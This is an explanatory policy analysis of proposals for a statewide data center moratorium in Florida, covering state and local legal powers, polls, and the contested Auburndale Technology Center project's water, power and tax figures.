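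A Republican governor has come close to a pause too. On August 3, Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of data centers waiting to connect to the state's main grid and said no project could move forward until the audit was complete (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). The grid operator then postponed its decisions on the first 300 or so projects until mid-December (Inside Climate News, *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*). State regulators later let the operator keep processing projects during the audit, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). That makes the Texas measure more of a screening than a moratorium.

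### Could a Florida governor do the same?

A Florida governor could slow some projects, but a reliable statewide pause would require a statute. Hochul's order works because many large projects in New York need permits from an environmental agency that answers to her. In Florida, counties and cities make the main decisions, and the governor has no general power to order them to stop accepting zoning applications.

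Florida also has no state permit for building a data center. The House companion to SB 484 would have required state approval after local approval, according to The Capitolist's *Florida data centers would be curbed under legislative bill* (2026), but the enacted law does not require it.

The governor has more influence over water and stormwater permits. He oversees the Department of Environmental Protection and appoints the boards of the five water management districts. But an applicant who meets the legal test is entitled to a water permit, and state law generally gives an agency at most 90 days to decide on a complete application. If the agency misses the deadline, the application normally counts as approved, so an order to hold applications for a year would conflict with existing law.

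Florida's courts have also limited what a governor can tell agencies to do. In *Whiley v. Scott* (2011), the Florida Supreme Court ruled that Governor Rick Scott had exceeded his authority by requiring agencies to get his office's permission before writing rules. Legislators responded in 2012 by affirming the governor's power to direct the agency heads he appoints. A court might therefore allow a governor more control over agencies today, but not the power to suspend a statute.

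Abbott's method would be hard to copy because Florida has no equivalent of the Texas grid operator, which manages one queue for most of the state. Florida's utilities handle their own connections.

A statute could bind both state agencies and local governments, as Maine's bill would have done. SB 180 would not prevent this, since it restricts only local governments. But the Legislature would have to pass the moratorium and then either get Donalds's signature or override his veto with a two-thirds vote in each house.

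### The case for a pause

Supporters are right that some of the rules are unfinished. Duke does not plan to have permanent rates for its largest customers until January 2028, and the state's study of large-scale data centers is not due until July 2027. A developer who gets building permits and starts work before then could gain the right to finish under weaker rules.

But few of the largest projects are likely to open that soon, because the power plants they need take years to build. A pause is therefore less urgent, but it would also be less disruptive, because many of the delayed projects would have been waiting for power anyway. A data center with its own turbines, like the one planned in DeSoto County, could be ready sooner.

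A pause is also useful only if officials use the time well. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that governments need to spend it gathering data and making companies more open with residents. Florida has already ordered a study, but the findings will arrive after the Legislature's 2027 session, which runs from early March to about the end of April. A one-year pause passed that spring would probably last long enough for legislators to act on the findings in 2028.

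Another argument for a statewide moratorium is that local pauses push projects into whichever county protects its residents least. Progress Florida, an advocacy group, started a petition in October asking the Legislature for a statewide pause. In *Take Action*, the group calls the issue "too big to be tackled piecemeal". At least 18 of Florida's 67 counties have pauses or bans, so developers can still choose from most of the state.

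The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it in Florida. DeSoto, a poor county that rushed a large project through its planning process, looks like the kind of place supporters have in mind, but other counties' pauses did not drive the project there. Its commissioners approved the first rezoning in March, before the earliest well-documented county pause. No developer appears to have publicly moved a project from a Florida county with a pause to one without. When Pasco blocked the project at Double Branch, the developer asked for an exemption. A county without a pause may also have other defenses, such as Alachua's zoning code.

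Small governments have trouble dealing with large developers, as DeSoto's rushed review suggests. In Texas, Hood County's commissioners twice rejected a moratorium in February after a state senator warned that they lacked the authority, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. State agencies have more staff and lawyers, but they can struggle too. Texas asked data center operators about their water use in 2026, and only 28 companies had answered by late summer.

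The state could lend its expertise without stopping construction, for example by writing model rules, much as New York is drafting guidance for its communities. But that wouldn't protect counties with pauses from lawsuits under SB 180. A state law imposing a pause would remove that risk, and this argument for a statewide pause is stronger in Florida than in most other states.

Supporters also point out that electricity and water cross county lines. A utility can spread the cost of a new power plant over customers in dozens of counties, most of whom have no vote on the project. Wells in neighboring counties may draw on the same aquifer. So a county commission is the wrong body to weigh the combined effect of several projects. But Florida already has regional water districts and a statewide utility regulator to do that. This argument justifies stronger rules from those bodies, and a pause only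 if they can't write the rules before the projects arrive.

### The case against a pause

Opponents say SB 484 has made a moratorium unnecessary. Max Gulker and Adrian Moore of the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, defended the bill in Your Observer's *DeSantis has better policy than rhetoric on data centers* (2026). They thought the bill addressed reasonable concerns about electricity bills and local control while letting construction continue. They said governments should treat a data center like any other large industrial project.

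Their article appeared on March 11, the day the House weakened the bill, and they had praised limits on nondisclosure agreements that the House removed. The enacted law still does much of what they described, but its gaps on electricity, water and noise are reasons to amend it. Whether those gaps also justify a pause depends on how many projects could take advantage of them before the law is amended.

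A second objection is that a pause would overrule communities that want a data center. Mills said she vetoed Maine's bill for the sake of one such community, the former mill town of Jay. Newsday reported that Republicans in New York likewise accused Democrats of taking control from local governments.

It is harder to find a community in Florida that clearly wants a data center. Fort Meade's commissioners approved one, and residents then tried to recall three of them. DeSoto's commissioners turned against a project they had tried to speed up. A Florida law could exempt places that vote for a data center, or projects already approved, which would have satisfied Mills. But exempting willing communities would not help utility customers elsewhere, whom a statewide pause is supposed to protect.

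Donalds objected mainly that investment would go elsewhere. Gulker and Moore estimated that a large data center typically supports more than 1,000 construction jobs for 18 to 24 months and more than 100 permanent ones. In New York, the construction unions opposed the legislature's bill partly because of these jobs. Ed Nadeau, who leads the state's pipe trades association, objected only to the bill's 12-month freeze. "We want these jobs," he said in Inside Climate News' *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*.

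New York's pause is less than five months old, so it's too early to tell whether investors will stay away for good. In Texas, groups of developers promised to comply with Abbott's audit, which suggests that they will accept some delay in a market they value. Florida's data center industry is less established, so it gives them less reason to stay.

Estimates of lost investment may also be too high. The law firm McGuireWoods estimated in *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) that local restrictions had blocked or delayed $64 billion worth of projects nationwide. Delayed projects may still go ahead, and some proposals were never likely to be built. Texas regulators suspect that much of the more than 470,000 MW waiting to connect to the state's grid is speculative, and they now require developers to put up $50,000 per megawatt.

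Brookings raises a different objection, that slowing construction will not reduce demand for computing. This is true, but it is a weak objection to a pause meant to protect Florida's water and electricity customers, who benefit if data centers are built in another state instead. It is a good response to Jolly's and Renner's arguments about AI itself. A chatbot that harms a child in Tampa can run on servers in Virginia, so a pause on Florida construction would not make it safer.

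### Will restrictions elsewhere send projects to Florida?

After the November elections, some Floridians worried that their state would get the data center projects other states had turned away. More than 1,000 people had mobilized against the proposed data center in Auburndale amid such fears (Bayron, 2026, *Could tech giants eye Florida for data centers after midterms?*).

Some evidence supports this argument. Pennsylvania, like New York and Texas, has become less welcoming to data centers. Its governor, Josh Shapiro, announced on August 18 that the state would stop giving them priority for permits, Fortune (2026) reported. Florida still has a sales tax exemption for the largest data centers and, according to Senate staff, comparatively abundant electricity.

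But restrictions in other states are weaker than they appear in headlines. New York lets projects with complete applications proceed, Texas has resumed processing, and Maine's bill failed. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that governors and legislators elsewhere were hesitant to follow New York. Most pauses in effect are local, so developers still have plenty of sites in the same state. Florida's own pauses also make it less attractive to developers trying to avoid restrictions elsewhere.

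Many of Florida's proposals predate the restrictions said to have caused them. Project Tango was already before Palm Beach County in November 2025, and developers were planning several others by February 2026. A jump in new Florida proposals after July would be good evidence of displacement, especially if they came from companies that had dropped sites in New York or Texas. No public record appears to show such a jump yet.

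Donalds wants Florida to get some of the data center investment that New York turned away, and residents in Auburndale fear that it will. Both assume that a restriction in one state sends data centers to another. If they are right, Donalds's policy would bring some of that investment to Florida.

### What do Floridians want?

Polls show that most Floridians don't want a data center nearby, but no public poll appears to have included a question about a statewide moratorium.

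The University of North Florida's July survey asked likely voters about "the building of an AI data center in your local area". The question first mentioned AI development and local revenue as arguments in favor, and energy costs and the environment as arguments against. Sixty-eight percent of respondents were opposed, including 51 percent who were strongly opposed. University of North Florida's *UNF Poll* (2026) reports opposition of 84 percent among registered Democrats, 76 percent among voters registered with no party or a minor one, and 52 percent among registered Republicans. Only 4.5 percent of the people contacted took part, though the pollsters weighted the results to match the electorate.

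The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Tallahassee, got less lopsided results from different questions. Its pollster surveyed 1,400 registered voters from July 20 to 26, with a margin of error of 2.62 points. They opposed state efforts to attract data center investment by 49 to 40 percent. They also preferred that their county commission reject a proposed data center rather than approve it, by 48 to 30 percent (Padgett, 2026, *New Poll*). Their main concerns were higher electricity costs (60 percent) and local water use (44 percent).

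The county question fits Donalds's promise of a local veto at least as well as Jolly's pause, because someone can want their own county to reject a data center and still think the next county should be free to accept one.

The closest thing to a direct test is an Oregon poll reported by the state's public broadcaster (OPB, 2026). It found that 66 percent of voters supported temporarily blocking the construction of AI data centers, including 77 percent of Democrats and 51 percent of Republicans. Oregon is more Democratic than Florida, so the overall figure probably overstates support for a pause in Florida. The Republican figure is more informative, because Florida's Republicans were about as divided over having a data center nearby.

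Opinion is also changing fast, so Florida's July polls may be out of date. Nationally, the share of people opposing new data centers in their area rose from 49 percent in the spring to 61 percent in a later University of Pennsylvania survey (Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*).

### What could the Legislature or Congress do next?

As of early December, no bill filed for Florida's 2027 session appeared to impose a statewide pause or specifically limit local ones. Legislators can generally file bills until the session opens in March, so this could easily change.

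Federal efforts to override state AI laws mostly target rules other than limits on data center construction. In December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states whose AI regulations it considered too burdensome, but he made some exceptions for rules on data center infrastructure, the Miami Herald reported. The task force is therefore a bigger threat to measures like DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights than to a construction pause. A July 2025 order eased federal regulation of data centers, but developers still need local zoning approval.

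DeSantis argued, broadly correctly, that an executive order can't override state legislation but that Congress could. The task force would need to persuade a court that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute, while Congress could pass a new statute that displaces state rules. A federal AI law would be more likely to override a moratorium that legislators justified by the dangers of AI than one based on concerns about land, water and electricity.

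Congress could also impose a national pause, which would apply in Florida whatever Donalds decided. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill to stop AI data centers above 20 MW until Congress passes a comprehensive AI safety law. The bill had gained little support by late July, according to Brookings. But Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has also called for a national moratorium.

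## Can a town or a governor stop a project that zoning already allows?

Once zoning allows a data center, a city has few ways to refuse it, and a governor has even fewer. The Auburndale Technology Center in Polk County is a test case for both. Its owner wants to turn two warehouses on a 75-acre industrial site, near Interstate 4 and Florida Polytechnic University, into a data center of up to 700 MW. The owner does not need a rezoning, the step at which DeSoto County's commissioners blocked a project in their county.

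### How the site got its approval

Commander drew much of the chronology from a statement that Auburndale officials posted in November. The city annexed the Pace Road land in 2023 and approved it for industrial development that December. Officials say the permitted uses allow a data center. Construction of the first two buildings began in early 2024. Pace Road DC Development bought the property in December 2025 and filed plans in November 2026 to convert the interiors.

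Vice Mayor Jordan Helms said the project went from initial concept to permit applications in 45 days, the fastest he had seen, according to a Center Square report carried on VoteWiser's *Byron Donalds* page. He was presumably counting from when the city first heard of it. By then, the owner had held the land for 11 months under a name in which "DC" probably stands for "data center".

Even earlier, in May 2025, CommercialCafe's *Central Florida Data Center Campus* advertised a 140-acre data center site in Auburndale for up to 350 MW. It is nearly twice as large as the Pace Road site, so it may be a different property.

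Residents who had packed the November 10 workshop could object again at a city commission meeting on November 16. They raised concerns about noise, water, electricity and the distance to schools and homes. The city is also considering a one-year moratorium on data centers that would exempt this one. As of early December, there was no public sign of a final vote on the moratorium or a decision on the conversion plans.

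### Do the project's figures hold up?

The data center would need about 350 MW at first and possibly 700 MW when complete. The first phase's demand would be nearly seven times the combined capacity of the operating Florida data centers in Cleanview's August records. By PolitiFact's rule of thumb, 700 MW would serve 420,000 to 700,000 homes, while Auburndale has about 22,000 people.

The company estimates that the site would use 4,665 gallons of water a day, about as much as 25 homes. At the national average rate, a 350 MW data center would use more than 500,000 gallons a day. The company promises a closed-loop cooling system on its website, but its estimate is believable only if fans cool the loop and almost all the water goes to restrooms and cleaning. The estimate may also leave out the water needed to fill the loop.

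Auburndale's estimate looks low compared with the Fort Meade proposal, also in Polk County. Fort Meade's agreement allows 50,000 gallons of city water a day for a project of about 1,200 MW, or 42 gallons per megawatt. Auburndale's estimate is 13 gallons per megawatt in the first phase, and half that at full size if the estimate covers both phases. A critic of the Fort Meade project said that no existing AI data center, even one with a closed loop, used as little water as Fort Meade's agreement allows, according to WUSF's *Fort Meade is one step closer to building Florida's first hysperscale AI* (2026). Her claim is probably too broad, but Auburndale would need to see the cooling design before relying on its own estimate.

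The company's projection of $1 billion in new tax revenue for Auburndale over 15 years is harder to check. It averages $66.7 million a year, or about $3,030 per resident.

Florida's constitution generally caps a city's property tax at $10 per $1,000 of taxable value. If property tax supplied all the money, the data center would have to be worth an average of at least $6.7 billion over 15 years. At a rate of $5, it would have to be worth $13.3 billion. A building full of AI servers could be worth that much if the owner keeps replacing the servers.

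The $1 billion might include other taxes, such as the tax Florida cities can charge on electricity purchases. It might also include property taxes that go to the county and the schools, in which case the city would get much less. A tax break would reduce the total too. In November 2025, Polk County's commissioners approved one for a business that planned a data center and more than 50 full-time jobs (Coulter, 2025, *Polk County Commissioners Approve Tax Exemption to New Business*). Nothing connects that business to Pace Road, and a county exemption would not lower city taxes, but Auburndale could be asked for its own.

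On the project's website, the company also promises $461 million in economic impact for the region, less than half of the $1 billion in tax revenue it promises the city. Both numbers could be right if they cover different periods, or if the impact figure counts only wages and local purchases. If they cover the same 15 years, they are hard to reconcile, because Auburndale would spend most of its $1 billion on things like salaries and roads, and much of that spending would stay in the region. Residents can't tell which explanation is correct without the company's calculations.

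### Why the proposed pause leaves the project out

The stated reason for the exemption is that the site's zoning already allows a data center. The owner therefore needs no rezoning, but a moratorium might still apply, because moratoriums often suspend uses that zoning permits. Lakeland's and Palm Beach County's both stop some pending applications.

Auburndale's exemption seems to be a way to avoid a lawsuit, because the owner bought land that the city had already approved and may claim a vested right to finish. DeSoto's commissioners had exempted pending applications on their attorney's advice, Suncoast Searchlight reported, but they could still refuse the rezoning later. Auburndale's commissioners may not get a similar vote.

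Helms said the city might need to revisit its land-use rules but that SB 180 prevented it for now. Hillsborough County interprets the law the same way. If Palm Beach is right about SB 484, Auburndale could tighten its rules for this project now, because 350 MW is far above the 50 MW threshold. Even then, the new rules might not apply to an owner who already had a right to build.

The city could also reconsider whether its 2023 approval covers data centers. If the approval names them, the city could hardly argue that it doesn't. If officials only inferred that a data center is an industrial use, they could have concluded the opposite, as Alachua County did. But changing the interpretation after the owner had relied on it would be much riskier than reaching the opposite conclusion at the start.

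### What the city still controls

City staff check whether site plans and building permit applications meet the code, and in some cities elected officials vote on the site plan. The city can require changes to drainage, traffic access, fire protection and anything else the code covers. But it can't deny a permit just because the public opposes the project. It must cite a legal basis for the denial.

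This stage may also get less public attention. In Palm Beach County, a project does not return to the commissioners after they approve its zoning, according to Stet News' *Neighborhood outrage knocks data center off fast track* (2025). It is unclear whether Auburndale's commissioners will vote on the conversion plans.

Careful review can still slow a weak application. In neighboring Lakeland, the engineering consultant for Project Swan canceled a review meeting after receiving the staff's first comments, according to FOX 13 Tampa Bay's *Lakeland data center proposal hits major roadblock after developer cancels review meeting*. The consultant could then provide more information, seek clarification or file formal applications, with no deadline. Auburndale's staff could be just as demanding, but an owner who answers every comment is entitled to a decision.

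**City water.** A water shortage can stop a data center without a land-use vote. *Haines City data center project stalled by water capacity shortage* (Bayron, 2026) reported in June that the fast-growing city, also in Polk County, did not have enough water for a proposed center. That project covers about 74 acres, nearly the same as Auburndale's, but would need up to 150,000 gallons a day, according to *Cielo Digital*, an entry in Baxtel's industry database.

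Auburndale's project would need about 3 percent of that. If the estimate is right, the city can hardly claim that it lacks the water. It could instead limit the company to its estimate by writing 4,665 gallons into the terms of service. The company would then have to ask the city if it later wanted to use evaporative cooling.

The city and the owner could negotiate a contract that limits noise, water use and generator testing, or guarantees a minimum payment. An owner whose zoning already allows the project has less reason to accept such terms, but might do so to get permits with less conflict, or to secure approvals for the second phase if that phase requires new buildings.

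Fort Meade's experience is a reason to read the payment terms carefully. Tampa Bay 28 reported that the developer offered the city $10 million, which Commerce Secretary Alex Kelly described as an advance on property taxes that the developer would recover through credits. Kelly also thought the promise of 450 jobs was probably too high. The operator might eventually have to truck out the old water in the closed loop and bring in new water, but nobody specified how much or how often.

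The city, Polk County or the state could buy the site if the owner agreed to sell. No price is public. A hypothetical price of $100 million would cost the city about $4,500 per Auburndale resident, and the city would also lose any tax revenue from the project.

Taking the land by eminent domain would be harder. The city would need a genuine public use for it, such as a park or a utility plant, and would owe full compensation. The owner would argue that the price should reflect the land's value as a data center site.

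A general noise ordinance is arguably not a land development regulation, so SB 180 might not prevent Auburndale from tightening one. A stricter ordinance would not stop the data center, but it could force the owner to buy quieter equipment.

### What the utility and the state control

No public document appears to name the utility that would supply the site. It is most likely Tampa Electric, which serves much of the area around Auburndale. Arradondo (2026) reported in *TECO files state plan to protect power customers from data centers* at the start of October that Tampa Electric was among the utilities that had submitted plans to the state for protecting other customers. If the site were instead in the territory of Lakeland's city-owned utility, Lakeland officials would set the terms and SB 484's tariff rules would not apply.

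Neither utility could refuse service just because the neighbors objected. Either could require the customer to pay for new equipment and wait until enough power was available, which could take years for a 350 MW load. No public information suggests that Pace Road DC has the foreign ties that would bar it from service under SB 484.

The Southwest Florida Water Management District may have more control over city water than SB 484 alone would give it. In April, it told Fort Meade that the city could not supply a data center under its existing water permit and that the project's water needed separate approval. The Miami Herald traced this to policies that the district had quietly adopted at the end of 2025. A data center in that district may therefore still need state review even if it buys city water. It is unclear whether the policies cover a request as small as Auburndale's, which is for 4,665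 gallons a day. The district would struggle to show that using so little water would harm the supply.

The Department of Environmental Protection handles air permits. Backing up all 350 MW would take about 117 diesel generators of 3 MW each, so the exhaust could be substantial. The department can limit emissions and running hours, and people whose interests a permit would affect can request an administrative hearing. But the department has to approve a project that meets the standards.

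A governor could get a vote if the project led to a new power plant. The governor and the three elected members of the Cabinet decide contested applications for most large plants that use steam, including the efficient gas plants that utilities usually build. If they tie, the governor's side wins. But they would be voting on the plant, which would probably serve other customers too, and they must apply the criteria in state law. The utility might serve the data center without building a new plant.

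State criticism alone can do little to stop a project, as the Fort Meade case shows. The day after the city's vote, Kelly wrote that the project's water demand appeared "woefully underestimated". He accused its backers of "reverse engineering" the process to commit regulators before they had answered basic questions, WUSF reported. His letter did not cancel the city's approval, but it did alert the permitting agencies to issues they should examine. A governor could have a similar letter sent about Auburndale before the city acts.

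### Could residents win in court?

MPR News (2026) reported that opponents of a data center in Pine Island, Minnesota, won a court order stopping construction while a judge considered whether the environmental review was adequate. The Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy had brought five such lawsuits over hyperscale proposals. In the other four, the developers agreed to wait for a ruling.

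Florida residents can't easily copy this, because the state has no general environmental review law for private construction. They can claim that a development approval conflicts with the city's comprehensive plan, but they normally have 30 days to sue. The deadline for challenging the 2023 approval passed long ago. A new site plan could start another 30-day period, though a court might limit the case to what the new plan changes. The losing side may also have to pay the winner's legal fees.

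Neighbors could sue over noise or fumes once the data center was running, and a court could order the operator to reduce them, but that would be too late to prevent construction. The owner can also sue the city, and a city of 22,000 may fear that lawsuit more than one from its residents.

### What would count as a community saying no?

Donalds has promised that a community can refuse a data center, but he has variously said that "communities" and "local governments" would decide. In Auburndale, the community and its local government may disagree about whether to refuse one.

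Residents would probably reject the project if the decision were theirs. More than 500 people attended the November 10 workshop, according to James Fishback, who lost the Republican primary to Donalds. Aubrey Jewett, a political scientist at the University of Central Florida, told Commander that the turnout was "a pretty good indication" that most residents were opposed. The turnout is decent evidence and fits the statewide polls, but 500 people are only about 2 percent of the city's population, and some may live outside it. A referendum would be a better measure, but Florida law prohibits local referendums on individual development approvals.

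If the decision belongs to the city commission, Auburndale has not rejected the data center plans. Officials were moving ahead with them in mid-November, and Helms said he was "neither for, nor against data centers". A governor would find this reading the easiest to apply, because a commission vote is public and final. But it is unfair to Auburndale if the commissioners want to refuse and state law prevents them.

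The third possibility is that the city consented in December 2023, when it approved the land for industry. Property owners need to rely on such approvals. But few people in 2023 would have expected an industrial site to need as much electricity as several hundred thousand homes. If an old zoning decision counts as consent, Donalds's promise means little wherever industrial zoning already permits data centers.

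His campaign said there would be no data centers in communities that did not want them. That best fits the first reading, which would also be the hardest for him to carry out.

### Has Donalds answered?

Fishback wrote to Donalds on November 12, asking him to tell the city commission that he opposed the project and to commit to using his full legal authority as governor to stop it. Fishback pointed out in the letter that more than 100 homes and two schools with about 1,300 students were within a mile of the site. He took the same request to the commission meeting four days later.

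Donalds's team did not immediately respond to The Center Square. Commander contacted his campaign and transition team on November 16 and 17 and reported no reply. Donalds appears to have made no public statement about Auburndale by early December. After the election, he repeated the promise in a post that did not mention the project.

Jewett thought Donalds could speak against the project now and suggest that he would get more involved after taking office. He said DeSantis could also intervene but might not bother so late in his term. Jewett expected the project would be hard to stop because the zoning was already in place and the owners might sue, though he thought the remaining permits might offer a way to "derail" it. Officials can deny those permits if the plans fail to meet a standard, but denying them to a project that meets every standard would invite the lawsuit he described.

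Craig Agranoff of Florida Atlantic University called the project an early test for Donalds but "not a crisis". He thought the pressure came from Donalds having to balance local skepticism against his backers in technology and development.

Donalds does not take office until January 5, 2027, but the decision may still be open then. State law generally gives a city 120 days to decide on a complete application for a site plan or similar approval, or 180 days if the application needs a formal hearing. For an application completed in November, the deadline would fall between March and May, or later if the owner agrees to wait. Building permits have separate deadlines.

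Donalds could use that time to ask legislators to exempt data centers from SB 180's limits on local zoning changes. The session starts in March, so a new law could come too late for Auburndale. It would help other cities more, because they could change their zoning before a developer bought land and filed plans.
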